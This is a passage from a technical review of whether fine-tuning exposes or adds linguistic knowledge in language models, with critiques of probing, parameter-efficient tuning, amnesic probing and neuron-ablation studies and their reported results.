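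Later work has mostly tested LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports first-order errors below 1% for LoRA and a similar method, on models with up to 34 billion parameters. The errors stay below 3% when the base model is stored at reduced precision.

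These figures are less impressive than they sound because they measure error relative to the output, not to the change in the output. If fine-tuning moves an output from 10 to 10.2, predicting no change is wrong by only 2%. The trained weights also differed from their starting values by less than 0.2% of the size of the full model. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024), which found similarly small errors, attributes this short distance to LoRA. We can infer little about full fine-tuning from either result, because full fine-tuning can change every parameter.

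*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* tests whether a first-order approximation of the model can be made to hold during fine-tuning. It trains RoBERTa-base with LoRA, adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, and measures how far the model's outputs are from those of the approximation.

| Strength of penalty | Distance, acceptability | Accuracy, acceptability | Distance, sentiment | Accuracy, sentiment |
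|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 80.2 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A moderately strong penalty brings the two models closer with almost no loss of accuracy, so good solutions exist near the pretrained weights. But even the strongest penalty leaves a considerable distance between them, and it lowers the acceptability score by 5 points. On sentiment, a weak penalty increases the distance, contrary to the paper's summary that stronger penalties reduce it.

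Even when fine-tuning departs from the first-order prediction, it may still rely mainly on the directions of its initial gradients. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a large language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, and infers that training mostly amplifies existing features rather than learning entirely new ones.

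"Existing" here means present in the gradients at the start of fine-tuning, not necessarily learned in pretraining. Researchers first developed this theory for very wide networks with random weights, which can learn a task from labels while their gradient features stay fixed. An untrained encoder also has gradients, and some of them may be useful for the letter rule. To credit pretraining with the features that fine-tuning amplifies, researchers would have to show that the same gradient classifier does worse when trained on gradients from an untrained encoder.

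## Whether fine-tuning exposes stored knowledge or adds new knowledge

*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) asks how far fine-tuning exposes capabilities from pretraining and how far it teaches new ones. RoBERTa's 13-point parsing gap is knowledge that the probe failed to read if fine-tuning exposes capabilities, or knowledge that 40,000 parsed sentences added if it teaches them. One way to investigate is to train only a small part of the encoder, which gives a series of tests between a probe and full fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly amplifies features that the encoder already has, a small change to the encoder should be enough.

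### Training only the bias terms

Many steps inside a transformer layer compute Wx + b from an input x, where W is a weight matrix and b, the bias, is a vector that is the same for every input. BitFit freezes every W and trains only the biases and the head. BERT-base has about 100,000 bias parameters, or 0.09% of the total.

A bias is the same for every sentence, but it can change how the layer processes each one. In the feed-forward part, the bias shifts the approximate threshold above which a hidden unit becomes active. Attention compares a token's query vector with the key vector kⱼ of every token j. A query bias b adds b · kⱼ to the score of token j, which shifts attention towards some kinds of token and away from others. The key biases do not change in training, because they add the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels it.

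| Encoder parameters trained in BERT-base | Share of all parameters | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0% | 62.1 |
| Query biases | 0.01% | 76.6 |
| Feed-forward threshold biases | 0.03% | 80.0 |
| Both of these | 0.04% | 81.1 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| Individual parameters chosen at random | 0.09% | 78.5 |
| All parameters | 100% | 82.3 |

Training only the biases closes the whole 20-point gap. On part-of-speech tagging, it also matches full fine-tuning, at 97.2%. Ben-Zaken and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly exposes stored knowledge. They stress that training a random selection of parameters does worse, but that still closes 81% of the gap, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on anything special about biases.

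The averages hide a pattern in the amount of training data.

| Task | Training examples | Frozen | Biases only | Full fine-tuning | Biases minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (RTE) | 2,500 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 70.5 | +1.8 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,700 | 81.1 | 90.4 | 89.0 | +1.4 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 7,000 | 71.4 | 89.2 | 88.9 | +0.3 |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | 31.9 | 58.8 | 56.4 | +2.4 |
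| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | 81.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 | +0.1 |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 105,000 | 68.7 | 90.2 | 90.7 | −0.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | 62.4 | 84.0 | 87.1 | −3.1 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 393,000 | 42.4 | 81.4 | 83.5 | −2.1 |

Full fine-tuning is ahead only on the three largest datasets. To test whether size was the reason, Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained on growing portions of the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Training only the biases worked better with few examples, but full fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew. This would be expected if training on large datasets adds more than the biases can store. Overfitting may also contribute, since full fine-tuning usually reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training examples and lost more accuracy on new ones.

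### Low-rank updates

LoRA comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It replaces a frozen weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is the rank of the update. In RoBERTa-base, a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while A and B together have 12,288 at rank 8. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged encoder.

With LoRA training 0.3 million parameters, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 on GLUE, compared with 86.4 in published full fine-tuning results. RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trained parameters, compared with 88.9. The base model's lead comes entirely from RTE, where LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning 78.7. The two methods scored about the same on the other seven tasks. On GPT-3, a decoder-only model with 175 billion parameters, rank-1 updates did nearly as well as rank-64 updates, although rank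 1 still means training 4.7 million parameters in a model of that size.

Hu and colleagues also compared a LoRA update with the weights it modified, using the query matrix in one of GPT-3's 96 layers. The original matrix had a size of 0.32 along the directions of a rank-4 update, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own four strongest directions. The update itself had a size of 6.91, over 20 times the original 0.32. They conclude that LoRA amplifies features learned but not emphasised in pretraining. The evidence is thin, because 0.32 is so small beside 21.67 that the update could almost as well be called new. They also don't expect a low rank to work for every task, and suggest that retraining the whole model could well do better on a task in a language missing from pretraining.

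### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers are enough if nobody chooses which parameters to change. They write the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + P v

where v is a vector of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the parameters, including the head. In the first-order view of fine-tuning, each entry of v is a weight on a random mixture of gradient features. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. A second version of the method also learns how strongly the update acts on each layer.

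| Encoder | MRPC | QQP | MRPC, with layer scaling | QQP, with layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 9,295 | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,389 | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 1,389 | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 774 | 207 | 774 |

The large model needs fewer numbers in every comparison but one of the eight, BERT on MRPC without layer scaling. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same general trend across many published models, though these also differed in their pretraining. When they pretrained a RoBERTa-base themselves, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily over the course of training.

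So a larger encoder can be easier to adapt even when its representations are no easier to probe. RoBERTa-large parses worse than RoBERTa-base when frozen, yet it needs a smaller update on both of these tasks. However, neither task is parsing, and the 90% threshold is lenient. In Ben-Zaken and colleagues' results, frozen BERT-base already reaches 91% of its fine-tuned MRPC score. A low intrinsic dimension on MRPC may therefore reveal little about what fine-tuning adds beyond a probe, although the metrics may differ between the two studies. A linear probe with two labels on BERT-base trains 1,536 weights, which is close to the intrinsic dimension in the table.

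### How much a small update can carry

The argument for exposure is that a few hundred or a few thousand numbers are too few to hold much new knowledge. Whether they are too few depends on how much information the labels carry, not on the size of the encoder. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples with two possible labels, so its labels carry at most about 3,700 bits. RoBERTa-large's 207 numbers take up 6,624 bits at 32 bits each, which is enough, in principle, to store every label in the training set. BERT-base's biases can hold about 3 million bits, and the acceptability labels carry at most 8,500.

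A small update during fine-tuning shows that the encoder already had most of what it needed to apply a rule, but the rule itself may still be new. The rule about matching first letters, for example, takes one sentence to state, and an encoder that already represents spelling might need only a small change to apply it.

Later work on large language models used far smaller updates. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. This update is too small to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems, so the argument from capacity is much stronger here.

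It is less clear what the 13 numbers added. In the same study's experiments on harder mathematics, the same model is listed at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 numbers raised it only to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the answer format or the test settings. The result also depends on the training method. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. With supervised training on written solutions, 13 numbers gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training uses capacity on irrelevant details of the solutions. Whether or not they are right, the size of the smallest sufficient update does not depend only on what the model knows. The study also found that larger models needed smaller updates.

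Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the dispute a formal definition. The hypothesis in their title holds that language models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. Critics had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot of further training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, for someone who has a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

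C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program includes any data, prompt or weight changes it uses. The information that the model contains about the task is the length it saves:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the experiments give upper bounds on its length. They covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes gave strong results on some tasks, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, much shorter programs reached the same level.

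Under this definition, the drop in C(T_δ | θ) suggests that post-training added information about the tasks. Alternatively, short programs may also exist for the pretrained model, and the search missed them. Both sides of the dispute can find support in these results, because a little information is enough for a good score but the last few points require far more.

### Random encoders and arbitrary labels

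Applying the same update to an encoder without pretraining is a better test than counting parameters. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) learned which of BERT-base's neurons to switch off, left all other encoder weights unchanged, and trained a head. Their update could therefore only remove things from the encoder. They compared this method with a multilayer probe and full fine-tuning. The scores below are for dependency parsing.

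| Method | Pretrained | Random layers, pretrained token vectors | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, multilayer probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Neurons switched off | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |

Switching neurons off closed 77% of the gap between the probe and full fine-tuning in the pretrained encoder, but gained almost nothing when the layers were random. Parsing accuracy stayed high even with just 72 on-off choices, one per weight matrix, plus the trained head. This is good evidence that pretraining built something useful for parsing that the probe missed.

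Fully fine-tuning an entirely random encoder gives a score of 74.5, nearly as high as the probe's score on the pretrained encoder. Griffiths and Musolesi's study lacks this baseline. Fine-tuning random layers over pretrained token vectors gives 79.1, which is higher than the probe's score. A transformer can therefore learn a good deal of parsing from labelled sentences alone, so a high score after fine-tuning does not show that the encoder had the knowledge beforehand.

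A small update may teach a model something new even if the same kind of update fails on a random encoder. *Probing via Prompting* trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the input, while keeping all of GPT-2's own parameters fixed. It trains the prefix on real parts of speech and also on the control task, in which every word has an arbitrary tag.

| GPT-2 with a trained prefix | Real parts of speech | Arbitrary tag for each word |
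|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 94.3 | 74.5 |
| Random | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.6 | 6.6 |

A random baseline can show that an update depends on pretraining, but not that the answers came from pretraining. In *Probing via Prompting*, the prefix does little better than guessing real tags on a random model, which on its own would look like clear evidence of exposure. The right-hand column has the same pattern for arbitrary tags, which pretraining can't have taught GPT-2. The prefix must have learned those tags from the labels, with the help of the word identity that pretrained hidden states carry.

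Small updates can also learn regularities in the labelled data. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained prompt vectors to extract facts from BERT-base, such as a person's birthplace. Accuracy was 48.6% with trained prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. But trained prompts also produced some correct answers from a BERT with random weights. A simple classifier with no language model got 24.6% by learning, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA. Some of the added accuracy therefore came from the training data, even though no test fact appeared in it.

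### Arbitrary labels for known facts

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, designed a task that needs knowledge from both pretraining and fine-tuning. They begin with a relation that a model already knows, such as the continent of a place, and replace each answer with a random animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tune all the model's weights on some of the places, using prompts about emblems in an imaginary novel that never mention continents. The test is whether a model that has learned that the emblem of Paris is the crab also gives the crab for Munich. To do this, it must combine the link between Europe and crabs, which it can learn only from fine-tuning, with the knowledge that Paris and Munich are on the same continent, which has to come from pretraining.

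For each relation they took three measurements:

- Generalization is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on places, or other subjects, that it did not see in fine-tuning.
- Recall is the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation, for example when it completes "Paris is located in".
- Pre-linearity is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the original answer from the pretrained model's hidden state for the subject, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

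The probe reduces each hidden state to 16 dimensions, so wide models don't give it more weights per answer. The study chooses the layer by cross-validation, which doesn't use the held-out subjects and ensures that the probe never scores a subject it trained on. Because the animals only rename the original answers, the same probe trained on animal labels would make the same predictions. Pre-linearity is therefore close to a frozen-encoder accuracy for the new task, and the study compares it directly with a fine-tuned accuracy.

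Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations on eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training subjects perfectly, but generalization varied greatly between relations. Within each model, pre-linearity and generalization correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across the relations. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled jointly for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects occur in a large pretraining corpus.

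Recall was a weaker predictor of generalization, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, or 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. So a model can state a set of facts correctly and still fail to extend a new pattern built on them. The choice of animals made no difference. On the smallest model, labels from 13 other categories gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, and repeated runs with new random assignments gave 0.92 to 0.93.

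The model's errors also suggest that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe detects, although most of the errors remain unexplained. If the model wrongly gives Munich a zebra, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the pretrained model's own top three in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

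The study is correlational. Nobody made a relation more linear and then checked whether it generalized better, so something else could cause both the linearity and the generalization. For instance, if pretraining texts describe European and Asian places very differently, that might make a place's continent easy to decode linearly and also easy to generalize from after fine-tuning.

It also concerns facts, not grammar. Learning where Paris and Tokyo are does little to help a model locate Munich, so facts missing from pretraining mostly stay missing after fine-tuning. Grammar is more regular, and thousands of labelled sentences can teach a model a rule that applies to new sentences, as the randomly initialised parsers show. Fine-tuning can therefore succeed on grammar where the probe failed, so the correlation would probably be weaker.

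### When frozen accuracy predicts fine-tuned accuracy

*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) tests whether probe scores predict fine-tuned performance across models rather than across relations. It covers 25 encoders and seven probing tasks, such as detecting swapped words or identifying whether the subject is singular or plural. For each of six GLUE tasks, a linear regression predicts the encoders' fine-tuned scores from their probe scores. When the regression used the best three combinations of probing task and layer, its error was lower than when it used random numbers, by between 42% (RTE) and 81% (QNLI).

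These figures probably overstate how well probes would rank a set of new encoders. Only five of the 25 encoders are separate pretrained models. The other 20 are copies that the researchers damaged with further training on scrambled text, which can lower probing and fine-tuning scores together. Seven tasks and 12 layers also allow 95,284 sets of three probe scores, so with only 25 encoders some sets will fit well by chance. On duplicate questions, RoBERTa and its damaged copies scored above 90% and most other models around 80%, so a probe score that only separates that group from the rest would predict these results well.

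Undamaged encoders with different kinds of pretraining are harder to rank. NeoBERT, for example, came third of six after fine-tuning but last when frozen. Frozen scores can also be misleading within a single encoder when tasks differ in their training data. In Ben-Zaken and colleagues' results, frozen BERT-base scores 42.4 on MNLI and 56.9 on RTE, both inference tasks, but after fine-tuning it scores 83.5 on MNLI and 70.5 on RTE. MNLI has three labels instead of two, which lowers its frozen score, but it also has over 150 times as many training examples.

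Frozen accuracy is most likely to predict fine-tuned accuracy when the comparison stays within one encoder, the probe can use that encoder's best layer, and the labels alone are not enough to learn the answers. It predicts poorly when encoders differ in their pretraining or when there are enough labels to learn the task from scratch. Tens of thousands of annotated sentences are close to enough to learn parsing from scratch, so RoBERTa's 13-point gap could reflect substantial amounts of both syntax that fine-tuning exposed and syntax that it added.

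## Testing where knowledge sits and whether the model uses it

Even if fine-tuning only exposed syntax that RoBERTa already had, two questions would remain: where in the network that syntax sits, and whether RoBERTa relies on it to predict words. Suppose that a probe on layer 6 of an encoder can tell that "The dogs in the yard are loud" has a plural subject. Researchers often run together four claims about such a result:

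- The subject's number is decodable from layer 6.
- Layer 6 computes it.
- Particular parameters store what the encoder needs to compute it.
- The encoder uses it to predict words such as "are".

The accuracy of a probe on a frozen encoder shows only that grammatical number can be decoded from the hidden state. Each hidden state is a running sum, so the state at layer 6 also includes what the token vectors and earlier layers contributed. A sharp rise in accuracy from layer 5 to layer 6 is better evidence that layer 6 computes number, but that layer may only have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read. A random-encoder baseline can show that pretraining matters, but not which parameters matter, because it replaces all of them at once. Probe accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the later layers have their own weights and may not depend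 on the direction that the probe reads.

The gap between probing and fine-tuning scores doesn't show where linguistic knowledge sits in a pretrained network or whether the network uses it to predict words. Full fine-tuning updates every layer, so the fine-tuned score can't be traced to a particular one. That score also comes from a network that has been changed to predict labels rather than words. To test location or use, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output.

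### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes only what its task requires. They trained sentence encoders on sentence pairs from the inference task MNLI. One training set contained only pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help with the task. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison encoders on ordinary MNLI samples of the same sizes.

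The encoders were recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, not transformers. These are the probe's scores for a recurrent encoder with averaged hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Property varies in training | Property never varies in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four encoders, the probe's accuracy never differed by more than 2.6 points between the two training sets. Memorised words can't explain the scores, because the words that carry the property in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set. Pretrained word vectors explain much of the accuracy. When the same recurrent encoder started from random word vectors and trained on all of MNLI, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random word vectors, accuracy differed little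 between the two training sets (63.8% and 63.1% on tense).

The filtering was imperfect, since the automatic labels for tense matched the probing labels only 89% of the time. A synthetic task avoids this problem. The encoder had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the "c" was unrelated to the answer. Encoders with smaller hidden states did equally well on the task but kept less information about the "c". If pretrained transformers behave the same way, a large model could have higher frozen accuracy than a small one on a property that neither uses.

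### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They removed a property from BERT-base's hidden states and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Their method trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the directions that the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until the classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the deleted directions, the new hidden state is

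h′ = h − UUᵀh

BERT's own output layer then predicts the word from h′. Deleting any direction could reduce accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for masked words at the last layer. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 57.0% of these words correctly on the corpus used for the first three rows and 57.7% on the corpus used for the others.

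| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Words correct, random deletion | Words correct, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Parts of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
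| Phrase beginnings | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| Phrase ends | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

A probe identifies where phrases begin about as accurately as it identifies the 12 parts of speech. Yet removing the information about phrase beginnings lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than a point, while removing the part-of-speech information lowers it by 24 points. BERT's output layer therefore makes little use of phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them.

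The row for dependency labels is uninformative because the procedure deleted all 768 dimensions of BERT-base's hidden states. With the words left visible, it deleted 738 directions, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Deleting random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%.

Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction. Six properties with such different numbers of classes are too few to establish a lack of correlation. The contrast between phrase boundaries and parts of speech is stronger evidence.

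The errors suggest the deletion did remove grammatical information. Without information about the 12 parts of speech, BERT's accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one case it replaced "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it.

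### What else the deletion removes

A method that deletes hundreds of directions probably removes more than the property it targets. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and added two methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, running from the average hidden state of the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE also deletes one direction per class in these experiments, and is proven to remove all linear information about the property. The table gives the percentage of masked words that BERT predicted correctly, with the result of deleting the same number of random directions in brackets.

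| Method | Dependency labels | Parts of speech, 45 classes | Parts of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Repeated classifiers | 17.0 (9.2) | 13.9 (4.7) | 33.3 (54.3) |
| Mean projection | 44.6 (56.7) | 34.2 (56.7) | 48.6 (56.9) |
| LEACE | 48.2 (56.5) | 37.6 (56.6) | 50.4 (56.7) |

With the original method, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results no longer show that BERT uses those properties. With the newer methods, deleting the targeted directions does more damage, as expected, but the effects are smaller. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech causes a loss of 6.5 to 8.4 points instead of 24, although all three methods reduce a probe to guessing. Roughly two-thirds of the original loss therefore seems to come from other information that the original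 method deleted along with parts of speech.

Random directions are also a weak control for the newer methods, because deleting them changes the hidden states much less than the targeted deletions do. For the 45 parts of speech, hidden states had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the originals after random deletion, but 0.78 after mean projection and 0.86 after LEACE. This difference could by itself explain part of the extra damage from the targeted deletions. A fairer control would delete directions that are unrelated to parts of speech but along which the hidden states vary just as much. The published figures also come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say the repeats they tried were similar.

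*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions? (2024)* compares several methods by how completely they change the target property and how little they change everything else. It finds a trade-off between the two and no method that is reliable at every layer. Methods that delete a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, for example from singular to plural.

### When later layers make up the loss

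Deletion can also understate how much a model uses a property, because the rest of the network may restore what the researcher removed. Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers above it. With the words visible, deletions in the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while deletions in higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46. The lower layers probably still carried the identity of each word, which allowed later layers to recover its part of speech. With the words masked, that information was unavailable, and after a deletion at layer 2 the later probes scored only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for guessing.

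If BERT still predicts words well after a linguistic property is deleted at an early layer, it may have rebuilt the property or used a copy that the deletion missed. The deletion removes only linearly encoded information, so a later layer can still use what is encoded nonlinearly. The same problem affects any experiment that switches off one component, since another may do the same job.

These experiments also show that the layers where a probe can decode a property are a poor guide to where the model uses it. When words were masked, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could decode that information accurately only in the upper layers. When the words were visible, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but removing the information did the most harm at layer 11, where BERT lost 41 points.

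Studies outside grammar have found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* reports that in image models that count objects, middle-layer vectors for the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the same positions, but changing those vectors had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality (2026)* splits a language model's hidden states into separate features and identifies which ones matter to a probe for true and false statements. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the outputs. Switching off an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

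Gradients offer a way to study use without deleting anything. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, take the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to a hidden state, and measure how much of it lies in the directions U that a probe uses:

π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

In a hidden state with 2,048 dimensions, 16 random directions would capture 0.8% of the squared gradient on average. A larger share means the loss is unusually sensitive to the probe's directions. To discount memorised words, they compare this share, on a logarithmic scale, with the share for a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

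They followed 12 properties through the pretraining of two Pythia models. Decodability usually rose and then levelled off. For parts of speech and most of the other categories, the loss's sensitivity peaked within the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, though it stayed above the control. Sensitivity first peaked before decodability rose most steeply for 11 properties in the 410-million-parameter model and 9 in the 1-billion-parameter model. A property can therefore stay easy to decode while the loss becomes less sensitive to it. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model could do without the property.

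### Neurons that respond to agents

To find out which parameters matter, Griffiths and Musolesi switched off individual neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, in their four small decoder-only models. They chose up to 20 neurons per layer whose activity separated one semantic role from the others. They set these neurons' weights to zero in each pretrained model, fine-tuned it on role questions, and scored it on the questions about that role.

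| Parameters in the layers | Agent F1 without agent neurons | Change | Time F1 without time neurons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 0.0 | −2.9 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | 11.5 | −1.9 | 9.8 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | 14.4 | +1.9 | 22.0 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | 24.0 | +14.4 | 7.3 | −4.9 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones, while time neurons help at every size. The evidence is weak because each number comes from a single fine-tuning run and the scores are very low. The largest model started at 9.6 on agents and 5.4 overall on this subset, whereas it reaches 65.8 on the full validation set.

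The figures are also consistent with a test of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, with 104 about agents and 41 about times. If so, the time effects amount to one or two questions, and the agent effects in the three smaller models to two or three. The rise of 14.4 points would be 15 questions, too many to attribute to chance in which questions were chosen, but it could still reflect a baseline run that happened to train badly. A bad baseline would also explain why removing the neurons for any of the four roles tested raised the largest model's overall score, by 1.0 to 5.8 points.

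The replications on published models are more reliable, with five runs each and random neurons as a control. They differ slightly from the original experiment in what they test. Griffiths and Musolesi trained only a head on the frozen model, then switched the neurons off without further training. This tests whether the model needs those neurons to use what it has already learned, while the original experiment tests whether it needs them to learn the task.

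| Model | Change in agent F1 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |

The smallest model in each family clearly depends on its agent neurons. The effect shrinks to about zero in the larger models but doesn't reverse, so the replications do not confirm that agent neurons interfere.

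Griffiths and Musolesi take the shrinking effect as a sign that larger models spread roles over more of the network. That is plausible, but 20 neurons are also a smaller share of a wider layer, falling from 4% in the smallest of their own models to 0.7% in the largest. Other neurons may also take over when the selected ones are switched off. When Griffiths and Musolesi switched off whole attention and feed-forward parts instead, the number needed to account for 80% of the total effect on agents rose from 2.3 in their smallest model to 21.3 in the larger GPT-2, but fell from 58% to 44% as a share of all such parts.

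### Steering a hidden state

Instead of removing a property, Li and Subramani changed its value. To turn a past tense into an "-ing" form, they took the average hidden state of each category and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state of a word such as "jumped":

h′ = h + λ(μ_ing − μ_ed)

In most of their models, λ = 5 was enough to change the predicted category in a large share of cases. They conclude that a few directions control inflection. But the prediction comes from their linear probe, not from the model. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure what the model would then generate.

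A probe that separates the two categories almost guarantees this result. Let w_ing and w_ed be its weights for them. Steering raises its preference for "-ing" by

λ(w_ing − w_ed) · (μ_ing − μ_ed)

The product is positive whenever the probe, on average, favours "-ing" more strongly for real "-ing" forms than for past tenses. At λ = 1, the average past-tense state lands exactly on the average "-ing" state, and λ = 5 moves it five times as far. The high success rate therefore shows little beyond the fact that inflection is linearly decodable. To show that the model uses this information, one would have to pass the altered state through the remaining layers and check whether the model's next words fit "jumping" instead of "jumped".

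### Grammaticality and string probability

A language model's behaviour can also understate what its hidden states contain. One way to test its knowledge of grammar is to compare the probabilities it gives to sentences, but probability reflects more than grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, yet people are more likely to produce it than many long, unusual grammatical sentences.

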